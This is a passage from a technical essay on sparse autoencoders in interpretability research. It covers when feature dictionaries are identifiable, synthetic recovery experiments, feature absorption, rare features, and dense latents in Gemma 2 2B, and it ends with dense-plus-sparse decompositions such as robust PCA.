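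These constants make the bound too loose for the example. A background with B = 100 has length 10, so the bound allows an error of 85, while the whole signal, 20 features at strength 1, has length 4.5. The bound falls below the signal's length only if the background is shorter than about 0.5. It has to be this loose because it covers every background of a given length, including one that looks like a sum of features, which no method could tell from signal.

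An isotropic background rarely resembles a feature. Someone who already knew which 20 features were active could fit their strengths by least squares, with an error of about √(B/d) each, or 0.21 for B = 100. This is accurate enough to measure a feature of strength 1. Finding the active features is harder because the search has to reject the largest background score among 16,384 candidates, which raises the level a feature must exceed from 0.21 to 0.92.

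## Learning the feature directions from the activations

The limits so far assume a known dictionary. A language model's dictionary is unknown, so an SAE has to infer the directions from the same activations that it decodes. Good reconstruction doesn't show that it found the right ones. If x = Yw, then x also equals (YA)(A⁻¹w) for any invertible matrix A, so a dictionary of mixed-up directions can rebuild every activation exactly. Sparsity usually distinguishes the two dictionaries, because A⁻¹w usually has many more nonzero entries than w. A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the data with sparse codes, up to the order and scale of its directions.

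### What makes a dictionary identifiable

When two features have perpendicular directions and each is often active alone, many activations lie along two rays, and the directions of those rays form the dictionary. If both features are instead active on every token with Gaussian strengths of equal variance, the activations form a round cloud, and no pair of perpendicular axes fits it better than any other.

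Real tokens rarely have just one active feature, so the rays are seldom visible. But all tokens with the same k active features lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, and single directions appear where such subspaces intersect. For example, tokens with features 1 and 2 active lie in one plane, those with features 1 and 3 in another, and the two planes intersect along the direction of feature 1.

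The usual assumptions follow from this picture. The number of active features must be small compared with d, or the subspaces fill the whole space. The combinations must vary, because if feature 1 never occurs without feature 2, no intersection of subspaces isolates feature 1. Strengths must vary within a combination, because two features that always come in the ratio 2 to 1 trace a line instead of a plane. Each combination must occur often enough to determine its subspace, which is hard for rare features. The dictionary also needs low coherence, because subspaces built from similar directions nearly coincide, and even a little background noise then makes it hard to locate where they intersect.

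### What the theory guarantees

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue in *From superposition to sparse codes* that features in superposition are recoverable in principle. They start from a theorem that, at the global minimum of the training loss, a classifier's representation is a linear function of the variables that generated the data. The theorem requires as many dimensions as variables, and they acknowledge that superposition breaks this requirement. They then apply the k·log(m/k) bound from compressed sensing, which assumes a known dictionary and no noise. For an unknown dictionary, they rely on older uniqueness results. SAEs fall short of what the theory allows, which they blame on the one-pass encoder.

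Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if two training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and codes, a definition that avoids the question of true features. Besides the restricted isometry condition described earlier, their theorem requires that the strengths within each combination of features vary in every direction of its subspace, and that every feature has some chance of being the only one two random tokens share. The theorem allows a reconstruction error up to a fixed bound on almost every token, and the two dictionaries converge as that bound shrinks to zero.

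If even one background direction is active on every token, the condition on shared features fails and the theorem does not apply to the dictionary. Any two tokens share that direction, so they can never share only some other feature.

Two further papers analyse the SAE's reconstruction loss without a sparsity penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the data is noiseless, that features fire independently and equally often, that no two feature directions have a positive dot product, and that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. As the features become rarer, the best SAE approaches the true dictionary, because almost every nonzero activation then contains a single feature and the ReLU removes the negative interference. When features fire together, even the best SAE shrinks some of them and loses others.

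The theorem assumes that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. At most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can meet this condition, so the theorem covers at most twice as many features as dimensions. Cui and colleagues put 200 features into 20 dimensions in their own synthetic test, where at most 40 nonzero directions could meet the condition.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) also assume noiseless data, with at most one active feature per token on average. They replace the loss with a simpler one that counts only tokens with exactly one active feature. They bound the resulting error by n²C(1 − S)², where n is the number of features, 1 − S is the largest probability that a feature is active, and C is the largest loss on any token. With one active feature per token on average, 1 − S is 1/n and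 the bound equals C, so the bound is informative only when features are active much less often.

An SAE with more latents than features can reduce the simplified loss to zero without learning any true feature direction, for instance by reconstructing each one as a sum of two wrong directions. An L1 penalty would remove this particular ambiguity, because writing a unit vector as a sum of unit vectors in other directions requires strengths that total more than 1.

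Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, describes Tang and colleagues' result as showing that only true recovery minimises the loss, but Tang and colleagues' theorem and worked example show the reverse. Dorrell makes no assumption about where the data came from, supposes that an ideal encoder has solved the L1 objective with non-negative codes, and derives conditions that the learned features must then meet.

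| Work | Main assumptions | Noise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | linear features, at most k active, enough dimensions | none | features are recoverable in principle |
| Nelson and colleagues | varied combinations and strengths, co-active directions nearly perpendicular | small bounded error | two training runs nearly agree |
| Cui and colleagues | independent features, no positive overlaps, activity close to zero | none | the best SAE has the true directions |
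| Tang and colleagues | far fewer than one active feature per token | none | zero loss is possible with no true direction |
| Dorrell | L1 objective solved to a local optimum | any | learned features must meet certain conditions |

None of the recovery guarantees apply when the background makes up most of an activation's squared length, as in the earlier example with B = 100.

### The 2022 toy experiment

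The practical case for SAEs began with synthetic data. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which Lee Sharkey and colleagues published in 2022, describes a test with 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. On average five features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1 and no noise, and some features were far more common than others. The researchers trained a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and as many latents as features. To measure how well it recovered the true directions, they took each one's cosine similarity with the closest learned direction and averaged over all features.

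The autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely over a range of penalties spanning nearly a factor of ten. Below that range, it still reconstructed the data well but did not find the features. Dictionaries up to eight times too large also worked, with larger penalties. We can't tell from the score what the surplus latents represented, because it includes only the best match for each true feature.

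The data were easier than the researchers intended. They wanted correlated features, but they drew only one sample from a correlated distribution and used it to set how often each feature fires. Given those frequencies, the features fired independently, as one of the authors confirmed to a reader. The authors also accepted that they had no principled reason to give all features the same scale. Another reader objected that so few features per dimension would cause little interference. The author who replied agreed that strong interference is "clearly the right regime for real networks" and that it probably explained much of the mismatch with their results on a small language model.

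### A harder test with no recoveries

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests SAEs under much stronger interference. The design comes from a research agenda by Lionel Levine on when an SAE recovers a known dictionary and when it merges features that occur together. The data have 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions and no noise. Each feature is active with probability 1/32, so eight are active per sample on average, at strengths between 1 and 2. In most settings, some features form parent and child pairs, where the child can be active only if its parent is, which lowers the number of active features.

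Plascencia trained plain ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on 262,144 samples, using 20 random starts in each of ten settings. A run counted as a recovery if every true direction had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. None of the 200 runs recovered all the directions, and no latent met the criterion for a merger of two features. Of 51,200 possible matches between a true feature and a latent, 215 occurred. Yet the autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly. Half the squared error averaged at most 0.0056, while the squared length of the samples averaged between about 10 and 19.

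The results for the settings in which half the possible pairs are nested are as follows. On average, six true features are active there.

| L1 penalty λ | Latents | Median best cosine | True features with a match of 0.90 or more | Active latents per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2 | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 256 | 0.51 | 10 | 75 |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15 | 78 |
| 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23 | 115 |
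| 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34 | 120 |

With 256 latents, random directions would give a median best cosine of about 0.35, so the autoencoders did learn something about the dictionary. Plascencia calls the outcome a diffuse phase. Across all ten settings, the share of latents active on a sample was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features.

Longer training did not help. When Plascencia doubled the number of updates in the setting with the highest median cosine, the median moved from 0.727 to 0.729. Training on random batches instead of the full data set reached the same plateau about 64 times faster, which made it practical to run all 165 settings of the design. None of those 3,300 further fits produced a recovery or a merger either, although a third of them could not have recovered 256 features because they had only 128 latents.

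This single-author preprint uses one draw of the dictionary and tests only the plain L1 autoencoder. The density figures include any latent with a value above 10⁻⁸, so many of the 75 to 122 active latents may contribute almost nothing. The low cosines do not depend on this threshold. Plascencia's conclusion that every learned direction is far from every true feature is too strong, given the 215 matches.

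### Too little information, or a failure to learn?

The result is informative about learning only if the true dictionary can decode these samples, which we can check against the Donoho–Tanner boundary from the previous section. With d/m = 64/256, L1 minimisation recovers typical codes up to a critical k/d of about 0.27, which is 17 active features, or about 23 if strengths cannot be negative. The samples here average eight active features, and only about one in a thousand has more than 17. The boundary is derived for very large dimensions and is less sharp at 64, but eight is comfortably below it. L1 minimisation with the true dictionary could therefore recover nearly every code. There were also plenty of training examples, since each unpaired feature was active on about 8,200 samples.

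A one-pass encoder would do much worse. With eight active features, an absent feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.54, and true strengths range from 1 to 2. Using the true directions and a threshold of 1, the encoder would mark about eight absent features as present in each sample and miss about a fifth of the features that are present.

The training objective may therefore favour the diffuse solution. With 64 perpendicular axes and a latent at each end of every axis, a one-pass encoder can rebuild every activation exactly, with a total strength of about 28 when eight features are active. The true code has a total strength of only 12. At the largest penalty that Plascencia tried, λ = 0.01, this difference adds 0.16 to the diffuse solution's loss. But even an encoder that was given the set of active features, and measured each by its dot product, would leave a reconstruction loss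 of about 1.0. By this rough estimate, sparse codes have the lower total loss only when λ is above 0.06.

Comparison with Conjecture's successful penalties also suggests that Plascencia's were too small. Converted to Plascencia's loss and scaled up for the stronger features, Conjecture's penalties run from about 0.02 to 0.2, above Plascencia's whole range. Larger penalties might not have worked, though, because alignment had already dropped as the penalty rose from 0.003 to 0.01. Plascencia leaves the cause open and lists a comparison with exact sparse coding as a next step.

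Other synthetic tests show how much the encoder and the sparsity rule matter. The false-score column in the table below gives the largest score expected from an absent feature when directions are random, as a multiple of a typical true strength.

| Test | Dimensions | Features | Active | Largest false score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 768 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.4 | TopK recovers 85% of features, L1 none |
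| Conjecture | 256 | 512 | 5 | 0.5 | L1 recovers nearly all |
| Nelson and colleagues | 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 0.9 | agreement between runs 0.61 with TopK, 0.999 with a five-step encoder |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 8 | 1.2 | L1 recovers none |

Nelson and colleagues measured agreement between runs, not agreement with the true dictionary. Their data included negative strengths, which TopK cannot represent, so part of its deficit is not due to the encoder. Allowing negative latents raised agreement between runs to 0.94. An encoder that revises its code in five steps raised it to 0.999 and cut the mean squared error from 0.318 to 0.001.

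Tang and colleagues' data are the easiest in the table, yet their L1 autoencoder found none of the features. They gave it 16,000 latents for 1,000 features, and Conjecture had found that oversized dictionaries need larger penalties, so a badly matched penalty is a plausible cause. Training can also get stuck where the gradient is zero, even though a perfect solution exists. In Tang and colleagues' smallest example of this, one latent responds to two perpendicular features and reconstructs both as their average, while a second latent never activates. They found that restarting inactive latents lowered the final loss on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B.

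### Feature absorption

Minimizing the sparsity objective sometimes produces the wrong features. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "labrador" along perpendicular unit directions p and c. Every labrador is a dog, so c is active only when p is. On a labrador token with both strengths equal to 1, the activation is p + c. Separate latents for the two features have a total strength of 2, while a single latent along (p + c)/√2 reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

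An SAE can therefore lower its L1 penalty on labrador tokens by 29 percent, with no loss of accuracy, by learning one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. This is called feature absorption. The "dog" latent activates on most dogs but not on labradors, because the labrador latent already includes the dog direction. A penalty on the number of active latents favours absorption even more, since only one latent is active instead of two. Levine's agenda contains a proof that this dictionary is the best one for two such features when the codes are exact.

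The preference weakens if the child sometimes occurs without the parent. Let r be the frequency of tokens with both features and s the frequency of tokens with only the child. For a small L1 weight α, the child's latent tilts toward the parent by about αr/(2s) radians. With α = 0.1, the tilt is about 3 degrees when the child occurs alone as often as with the parent, and about 12 degrees when it occurs alone a fifth as often. In a strict hierarchy, s is zero, so the latent tilts the full 45 degrees and the parent's latent switches off. Any other feature that often occurs with the child causes the same kind of distortion, but it is smaller if the child also occurs without that feature.

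Dorrell derives a condition that any two latents in an optimal L1 dictionary must satisfy. Let θ be the angle between their learned directions and μ the second latent's average strength over all tokens. Among the tokens where the first latent is off, the second must reach (1 − cos θ)μ on at least one token and be no higher than that on at least one token. Independent features easily satisfy this condition. But if the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", the second is always zero when the first is off, so the condition can hold only if cos θ = 1, which would make the two directions identical. An optimal L1 dictionary therefore never contains a latent that is active only when another one is.

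Feature splitting satisfies the rule differently, by replacing the "dog" latent with a separate latent for each breed. Dorrell shows that splitting has no natural stopping point. Whenever two latents are active on a token, replacing them with one new latent along their sum would give a lower L1 penalty, so with unlimited width an L1 dictionary can reach its optimum with one latent for every data point. A larger SAE is therefore not necessarily closer to the model's own features.

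In an SAE trained on the small language model GPT-2, Dorrell found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to French text or computer code. The absence of violations on familiar text means that training had optimized the SAE's objective well. GPT-2 may still have hierarchical features, because the objective would have removed them from the dictionary.

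*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found this behaviour in language-model SAEs using a task with known answers. A latent for "starts with S" failed to activate on the word "short" because a latent specific to that word supplied the "starts with S" direction instead. The absorption rate measures how often this happens. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann et al., 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE at an L0 of 40, and 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE.

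A Matryoshka SAE contains a series of nested dictionaries, from the first few latents up to the full set, and each must reconstruct the activation by itself. If the smallest dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", its squared error on a labrador token is 2 when the "dog" latent stays off and 1 when it activates. The extra error from leaving "dog" off outweighs the saving in sparsity.

The remedy introduces a smaller distortion. The single latent that best reconstructs both kinds of dog token is tilted from the "dog" direction toward "labrador" by an angle θ with tan 2θ = 2r/q, where r is the frequency of labrador tokens and q that of other dog tokens. If one in ten dog tokens is a labrador token, θ is about 6 degrees.

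### The wrong number of active latents

The same lean appears without any hierarchy when an SAE can use too few latents per token. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 occur sometimes alone and sometimes together, and a TopK SAE has two latents and k = 1. If its latents match the true directions, the SAE leaves a squared error of 1 on every token that has both features. If the first latent leans toward feature 2 by an angle θ, that error drops to 1 − sin 2θ, while the error on tokens with only feature 1 rises from 0 to sin²θ. For small angles, the drop is roughly proportional to θ and the rise to θ², so a small enough lean always lowers the average error.

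Reconstruction error is lowest when the angle θ between the latent and the true direction satisfies tan 2θ = 2b/a, where a is the frequency of tokens with only feature 1 and b is the frequency of tokens with both features. If a = b, the latent is 32 degrees from the true direction, a cosine similarity of 0.85. The true dictionary then has 2.6 times the reconstruction error of the mixed one, so researchers who pick the SAE with the lowest error at this L0 would pick one with the wrong features.

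Too many active latents cause a different problem. With k = 2 in the same example, both latents can be rotated 20 degrees away from each other, and positive amounts of the two still rebuild every activation exactly. Both latents then respond to each feature, and TopK has no penalty that makes this solution score worse than the true one. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue more generally that too low an L0 mixes correlated features, too high an L0 permits other mixtures, and most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

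An L1 penalty controls the number of active latents only indirectly, and its strength has to fall in the right range, as Conjecture found on toy data. Nobody knows the correct number of active latents for a language model, and any fixed number k will probably be wrong for some tokens.

### Rare features

A rare feature contributes little to the loss and appears in few training examples. Nelson and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on 512 million tokens in batches of 2,048. A feature that occurs on one token in a million would appear about 500 times during training, or about once every 500 batches.

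Simple averaging gives a rough estimate of how many examples are needed to learn a feature's direction. Suppose we knew every token on which a feature is active at strength 1. If each of these tokens has k active features and a background of squared length B, the average of n such activations, minus the overall mean, is the feature's direction plus an error of squared length (k − 1 + B)/n, provided the other features and the background are unrelated to the feature. With 20 active features and a background of squared length 100, reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the true direction takes about 1,100 examples. If the feature occurs once per million tokens, that requires 1.1 billion tokens. Subtracting the other 19 features perfectly would only reduce the number of examples to about 930, because the background remains. An SAE's task is harder because it must also find the relevant tokens.

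A wider dictionary may not learn the rare features even when there are enough examples of them. At α = 0.1, a latent for a feature of strength 1 that occurs on one token in a million lowers the average loss by about 0.9 millionths. A latent for the combination of two common features that coincide on one token in a thousand lowers it by 59 millionths, about 65 times as much. This weakens Engels and colleagues' assumption that the latents represent the most common features. If some latents represent combinations instead, the SAE learns fewer features than its width suggests, and its reconstruction error includes more of the rare ones.

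## Dense background that carries information

Unlike rare features, directions that are active on nearly every token are easy for an SAE to find, because they appear in every training batch and often have large variance. But a sparse code is poorly suited to representing them. Researchers call an SAE latent a dense latent if it is active on a large share of tokens, and they usually set the threshold at 10 percent.

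### What an always-active direction costs

L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. A feature that occurs on one token in a thousand adds 0.001 to it, while a direction that is active on every token adds 1. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, 24 such directions would take up 40 percent of the active latents and leave 36 per token for everything else. As in the earlier examples with too few active latents, this shortage pushes the remaining latents to mix correlated features, so dense background can distort sparse features unrelated to it.

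Under an L1 penalty, an SAE also tends to use two latents for a direction v whose strength a can be positive or negative. Latents can't be negative, so one latent along v covers only the positive values. The SAE could shift its bias to −cv and let a single latent carry a + c, which stays positive if c is large enough. But if a is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, c must be about 3s to cover nearly every token, and the latent then has an average value of 3s. Two latents along v and −v have an average total of only 0.8s, so their L1 penalty is much lower.

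A penalty on the number of active latents also favours the pair, because both latents can switch off when a is small. Under the JumpReLU rule, activating a latent lowers the loss only when a² exceeds λ. If s is three times √λ, one of the two latents is active on 74 percent of tokens, so each fires on 37 percent. A direction that is always active therefore appears in the dictionary as two latents that are each active on less than half of tokens, and the values near zero become reconstruction error.

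When several dense directions have Gaussian strengths of equal variance, they form the round cloud described in the discussion of identifiability. The data then determine the subspace these directions span, but not the individual directions.

### Opposed pairs

Language-model SAEs show this pattern. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer. They gave each latent i an antipodality score,

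max over j ≠ i of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ),

where e is a latent's encoder direction and d its decoder direction. The score is close to 1 when another latent points the opposite way in both the encoder and the decoder. Two near-copies would score just as high, but the researchers found only opposites among the high scorers. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and on Gemma's last layer gave the same picture, so the pairs do not depend on the JumpReLU rule.

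Two workshop papers had already reported such pairs. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* adds that the two members of a pair never fire together, and that SAEs trained from different random starts find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. It also reports that dense latents are unusually similar to the SAE's bias vector, which would make sense for a direction whose average strength is not zero, since the bias can supply that average. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan found in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* that dense latents align with high-variance directions in the residual stream.

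The SAE's format produces the opposed pairs, but it may not be what makes the features dense. A cross-layer transcoder is a related tool that predicts the outputs of a model's MLPs instead of reconstructing its activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features of a transcoder with 30 million features, found plausible meanings for six, and saw no opposed pairs. Two features had complementary meanings, one for tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence and the other for tokens that might, but their cosine was only −0.14. The researchers had expected a transcoder with so many features to split the dense ones into sparser pieces. Because these ten had not split, they saw a hint that all of them have some role. They presented this as informal work, comparable to a few minutes at a lab meeting.

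### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes with automatic tests.

| Class | Test | Where or how many |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation beyond ±0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, text position in all layers |
| Context binding | over 75% of the changes that steering causes go in the intended direction | middle layers |
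| Entropy regulation | over 20% of the encoder direction lies where the output matrix hardly reads | last layers |
| Letters | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens begin with the same character | 21 dense latents in layer 25 |
| Part of speech | whether the token is a content word predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | mostly early layers |
| Principal component | cosine above 0.75 with the first principal component | one opposed pair |

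Position latents are the least surprising class, because every token has a position and a model needs to track how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop. One latent that tracked the start of paragraphs was unaffected by line breaks that the researchers inserted in the middle of paragraphs, so it follows paragraph structure and not just the newline character.

The entropy class has the best-understood mechanism. After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream by its root-mean-square size (RMSNorm), and the unembedding matrix then turns the result into a score for each possible next token. A component n in certain directions has almost no direct effect on the scores, but it makes the vector longer. Normalisation multiplies the rest of the stream, r, by a factor proportional to 1/√(‖r‖² + ‖n‖²). If n is as long as r, all the scores shrink to 71 percent of their size without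 n, which makes the prediction less confident.

Sun and colleagues tested this in layer 25 by overwriting the residual stream's value along the direction of one latent at a time. Removing one pair of latents this way lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, and the effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation factor fixed. Some other latents in the class had almost no effect on entropy, so the class probably contains more than one kind of signal.

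Letter latents raise or lower the scores of many possible next tokens that share a first letter. The "starts with S" latent in the work on feature absorption responds to the current token instead. A latent for R fired on 16 percent of tokens. Others are narrower and sparse, such as one for "br" that fired on 0.6 percent, so letter latents fall on both sides of the 10 percent threshold for density. Layer 25 has 114 letter latents, of which 21 are dense. Those 21 make up a fifth of the layer's dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents in total, or 0.6 percent of the dictionary. Each dense latent fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so on average more than ten are active on each token.

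Context binding is the hardest class to establish. In some middle-layer pairs, one member stays active for long stretches of text, and the other takes over when the subject changes. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works as a register, which marks the current topic without a fixed meaning of its own.

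To test this, they had the model continue a text while they removed the pair's directions and added one member back at twice its earlier strength in that text. A second language model judged whether the continuation was closer to passages where one latent had fired or to passages where the other had. For the best pairs, it labeled 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when the comparison passages came from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts.

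The high rate for other texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because a continuation about casinos will seldom resemble passages about healthcare, whatever the latent encodes. A latent with a fixed but abstract meaning, such as "new information about the main subject", could produce the same numbers if the judge failed to recognise that meaning. The researchers concede they cannot rule this out. The steering does show that the direction affects what the model writes next.

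The classes of dense latents also vary by layer. Dense latents in early layers depend on the token and its position, those in the middle layers are more conceptual, and those in the last layers control the output. The proportion of dense latents is steady from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents share one subspace across layers 0 to 4 and another across layers 10 to 22, with a sharp change near the end. A background estimated in one layer therefore cannot be used for the whole model.

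Across all layers, these classes cover less than half of the dense latents. The rest may carry information that nobody has identified, or they may be a by-product of training.

### The case that they are artefacts

SAEs can produce dense latents for reasons unrelated to dense features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) points out that as the number of active latents approaches d, an SAE can reconstruct well by learning the directions of greatest variance and using them on every token. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, many latents became dense once the SAEs had 256 active latents per token, and especially at 512, where the latents also seemed less interpretable. Most SAEs in use are far sparser, so this cannot explain dense latents in general.

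Too few active latents can also cause problems. In a synthetic test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. All its latents mixed several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst. As in the earlier two-feature example, the SAE reconstructed inputs better than the true dictionary did at the same L0, with a squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. A latent that mixes many features has a sizeable dot product with most inputs and may fire often for that reason alone.

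A third argument concerns the sparsity penalty. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed in 2025 that an L0 penalty depends only on the average firing frequency. It is indifferent between an SAE whose latents are all rare and one with a few very frequent latents and many rarer ones. If fᵢ is the frequency of latent i, the usual penalty is proportional to Σfᵢ. They added a quadratic term, which gives a penalty proportional to

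Σᵢ (fᵢ + fᵢ²/f₀),

where f₀ sets the frequency at which the second term takes over. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The latents' automatic interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent fires, stayed level or improved. These scores measure how well a language model can describe a latent from sample passages and then predict its activity on new ones.

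The penalty also rewards splitting dense latents into sparser ones, so the ease of removing them doesn't show that the SAE did not need them. With f₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on half of all tokens contributes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 to the penalty. Ten latents that each fire on a different tenth of those tokens contribute 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in total. The dictionary would look sparser even though the activations had not changed. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and say they are unsure whether removing dense latents is desirable. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that the latents might be axes of a dense subspace, which would look uninterpretable individually, and that splitting them would move the SAE further from the model's own features. The authors who replied agreed that this was plausible.

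### What the retraining test excludes

To try to settle the question, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B with a billion tokens of web text. They then zeroed each activation's component in the span of the SAE's dense latents and trained a new SAE on the result. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the span of an equal number of non-dense latents instead. They ran the experiment with 16,384 latents and again with 32,768.

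The SAEs trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the controls learned about as many as before. Dense latents appeared within the first 100,000 training steps and persisted as training continued.

This result rules out the simplest artefact theory, that SAE training produces dense latents whatever the data. It also counts against the idea that dense latents are random mixtures of sparse features from all over the space. If the TopK SAE had about as many dense latents as the Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer, those latents spanned at most about 120 of the 2,304 dimensions. Removing 120 dimensions takes away about 5 percent of the squared length of a sparse feature with a random direction. The sparse features were therefore nearly intact, and the new SAE should have mixed them into dense latents again.

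The test does not rule out a group of sparse features that share a small subspace. Suppose 500 features are confined to 50 dimensions and each is active on 4 percent of tokens. About 20 are active at a time, or 0.4 per dimension, which is above the Donoho–Tanner boundary even for non-negative strengths. L1 minimisation could not decode them even with the true dictionary. The SAE's input would be nearly Gaussian along those 50 directions, and removing them would remove the dense latents too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features and call telling the two apart an open problem.

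Another problem with the control is that it matches the number of latents removed but not the amount of variance, and a dense subspace usually has far more of it. A better control would remove a subspace of sparse features with equal variance. Retraining shows only that the activations have a dense subspace. The entropy and steering experiments are better evidence of whether the model uses it.

### Why low-rank background is separable

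A background confined to a few dimensions is much easier to deal with than one spread over all of them. Let the background lie in a subspace of r dimensions, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Subtracting the projection,

x′ = x − UUᵀx,

removes the background completely. As before, a random feature loses r/d of its squared length on average, which is 1.04 percent for r = 24 and d = 2,304. The loss also varies little between features. Its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, and the unluckiest of 16,384 random features loses about 2.6 percent.

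In the earlier example, with 20 active features and a background of squared length 100, the largest false score was about 1.0, as high as a typical true score. If the whole background lies in 24 known dimensions, projecting them out lowers the largest false score to 0.41 and leaves true scores at 0.99, so thresholding works almost perfectly again.

An isotropic background is spread evenly across all d dimensions, so no small subspace contains most of it. Projecting out any r dimensions removes a fraction r/d of the background's variance and the same fraction of each feature's squared length. The ratio of the squared true score to the variance of the background's false scores falls slightly, from d/B to (d − r)/B. Halving the background therefore requires removing half the dimensions, which also halves every feature's squared length.

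Low-rank background is also easier to find. In the example, it has a variance of 100/24, or about 4.2, along each of its directions. If the 20 sparse features are spread evenly, they contribute about 0.009 per direction. That is nearly 500 times less, a gap that PCA easily finds. Isotropic background adds the same 0.04 to the variance of every direction, so it creates no gap.

Another option is whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs on both raw and whitened Gemma activations. After whitening, 24 dense dimensions make up only 1 percent of the total variance, so using latents to represent them does little to reduce the SAE's reconstruction error. But whitening doesn't remove the dense activity, and it amplifies low-variance directions, including any that contain only unstructured noise.

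All these figures depend on the sparse features having random directions relative to the background. This condition can fail for the letter latents. If the sparse latent for "br" points partly along the dense direction for B, projecting out that direction also removes part of the "br" latent.

### Robust PCA and dense-plus-sparse coding

Statisticians have studied this kind of separation for some time. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues, in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2011), considered a data matrix M that is the sum of a low-rank matrix L and a sparse matrix S, with neither known. Their standard illustration is surveillance video, where each column of M is a frame, L is the nearly constant background and S contains the people walking through. They minimise

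‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M,

where ‖L‖∗ is the sum of L's singular values. The singular values measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its principal directions, so penalising their sum favours low rank in the same way that the L1 norm favours sparsity. Under certain conditions, the solution recovers both parts exactly. L must not itself be concentrated in a few entries, and the nonzero entries of S must be scattered and not aligned in a few rows or columns. Without such conditions the problem has no definite answer, since a matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and low-rank.

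Transformer activations differ from video in one important way. A person in a frame changes a few pixels, but a sparse feature changes all d coordinates of the activation. The signal is sparse only when written in terms of the dictionary. Abiy Tasissa and colleagues studied a closer model, in which each data point is

x = Ac + Yw,

where A has r columns, the coefficients c are dense, and w is sparse. By the same argument as for a sparse code alone, the solution is unique if the columns of A and any 2k directions of the dictionary are always linearly independent. For directions in general position, this requires r + 2k ≤ d. In the example, 24 dense dimensions lower the largest guaranteed k from 1,152 to 1,140, a small price for a background of any strength.

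That argument takes A and Y as known. Removing the dense part first should also help with learning Y, since the identifiability theorem by Nelson and colleagues does not cover directions that are always active. But removing it requires a good estimate of its subspace, and a low-rank estimate can mistakenly include a sparse feature with large activations.

### A dense path beside the SAE

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, built the dense part into the SAE. They added a linear path in parallel with the sparse latents, which gives a reconstruction of roughly the form

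x̂ = A(Hx) + Dz + b.

H maps the activation to 24 numbers, and A maps them back to activation space. These numbers can be positive or negative and have no sparsity penalty, so an always-active direction no longer requires a pair of latents or adds to L0. Together, H and A have about 110,000 parameters, while an ordinary SAE with 16,384 latents at this width has about 75 million.

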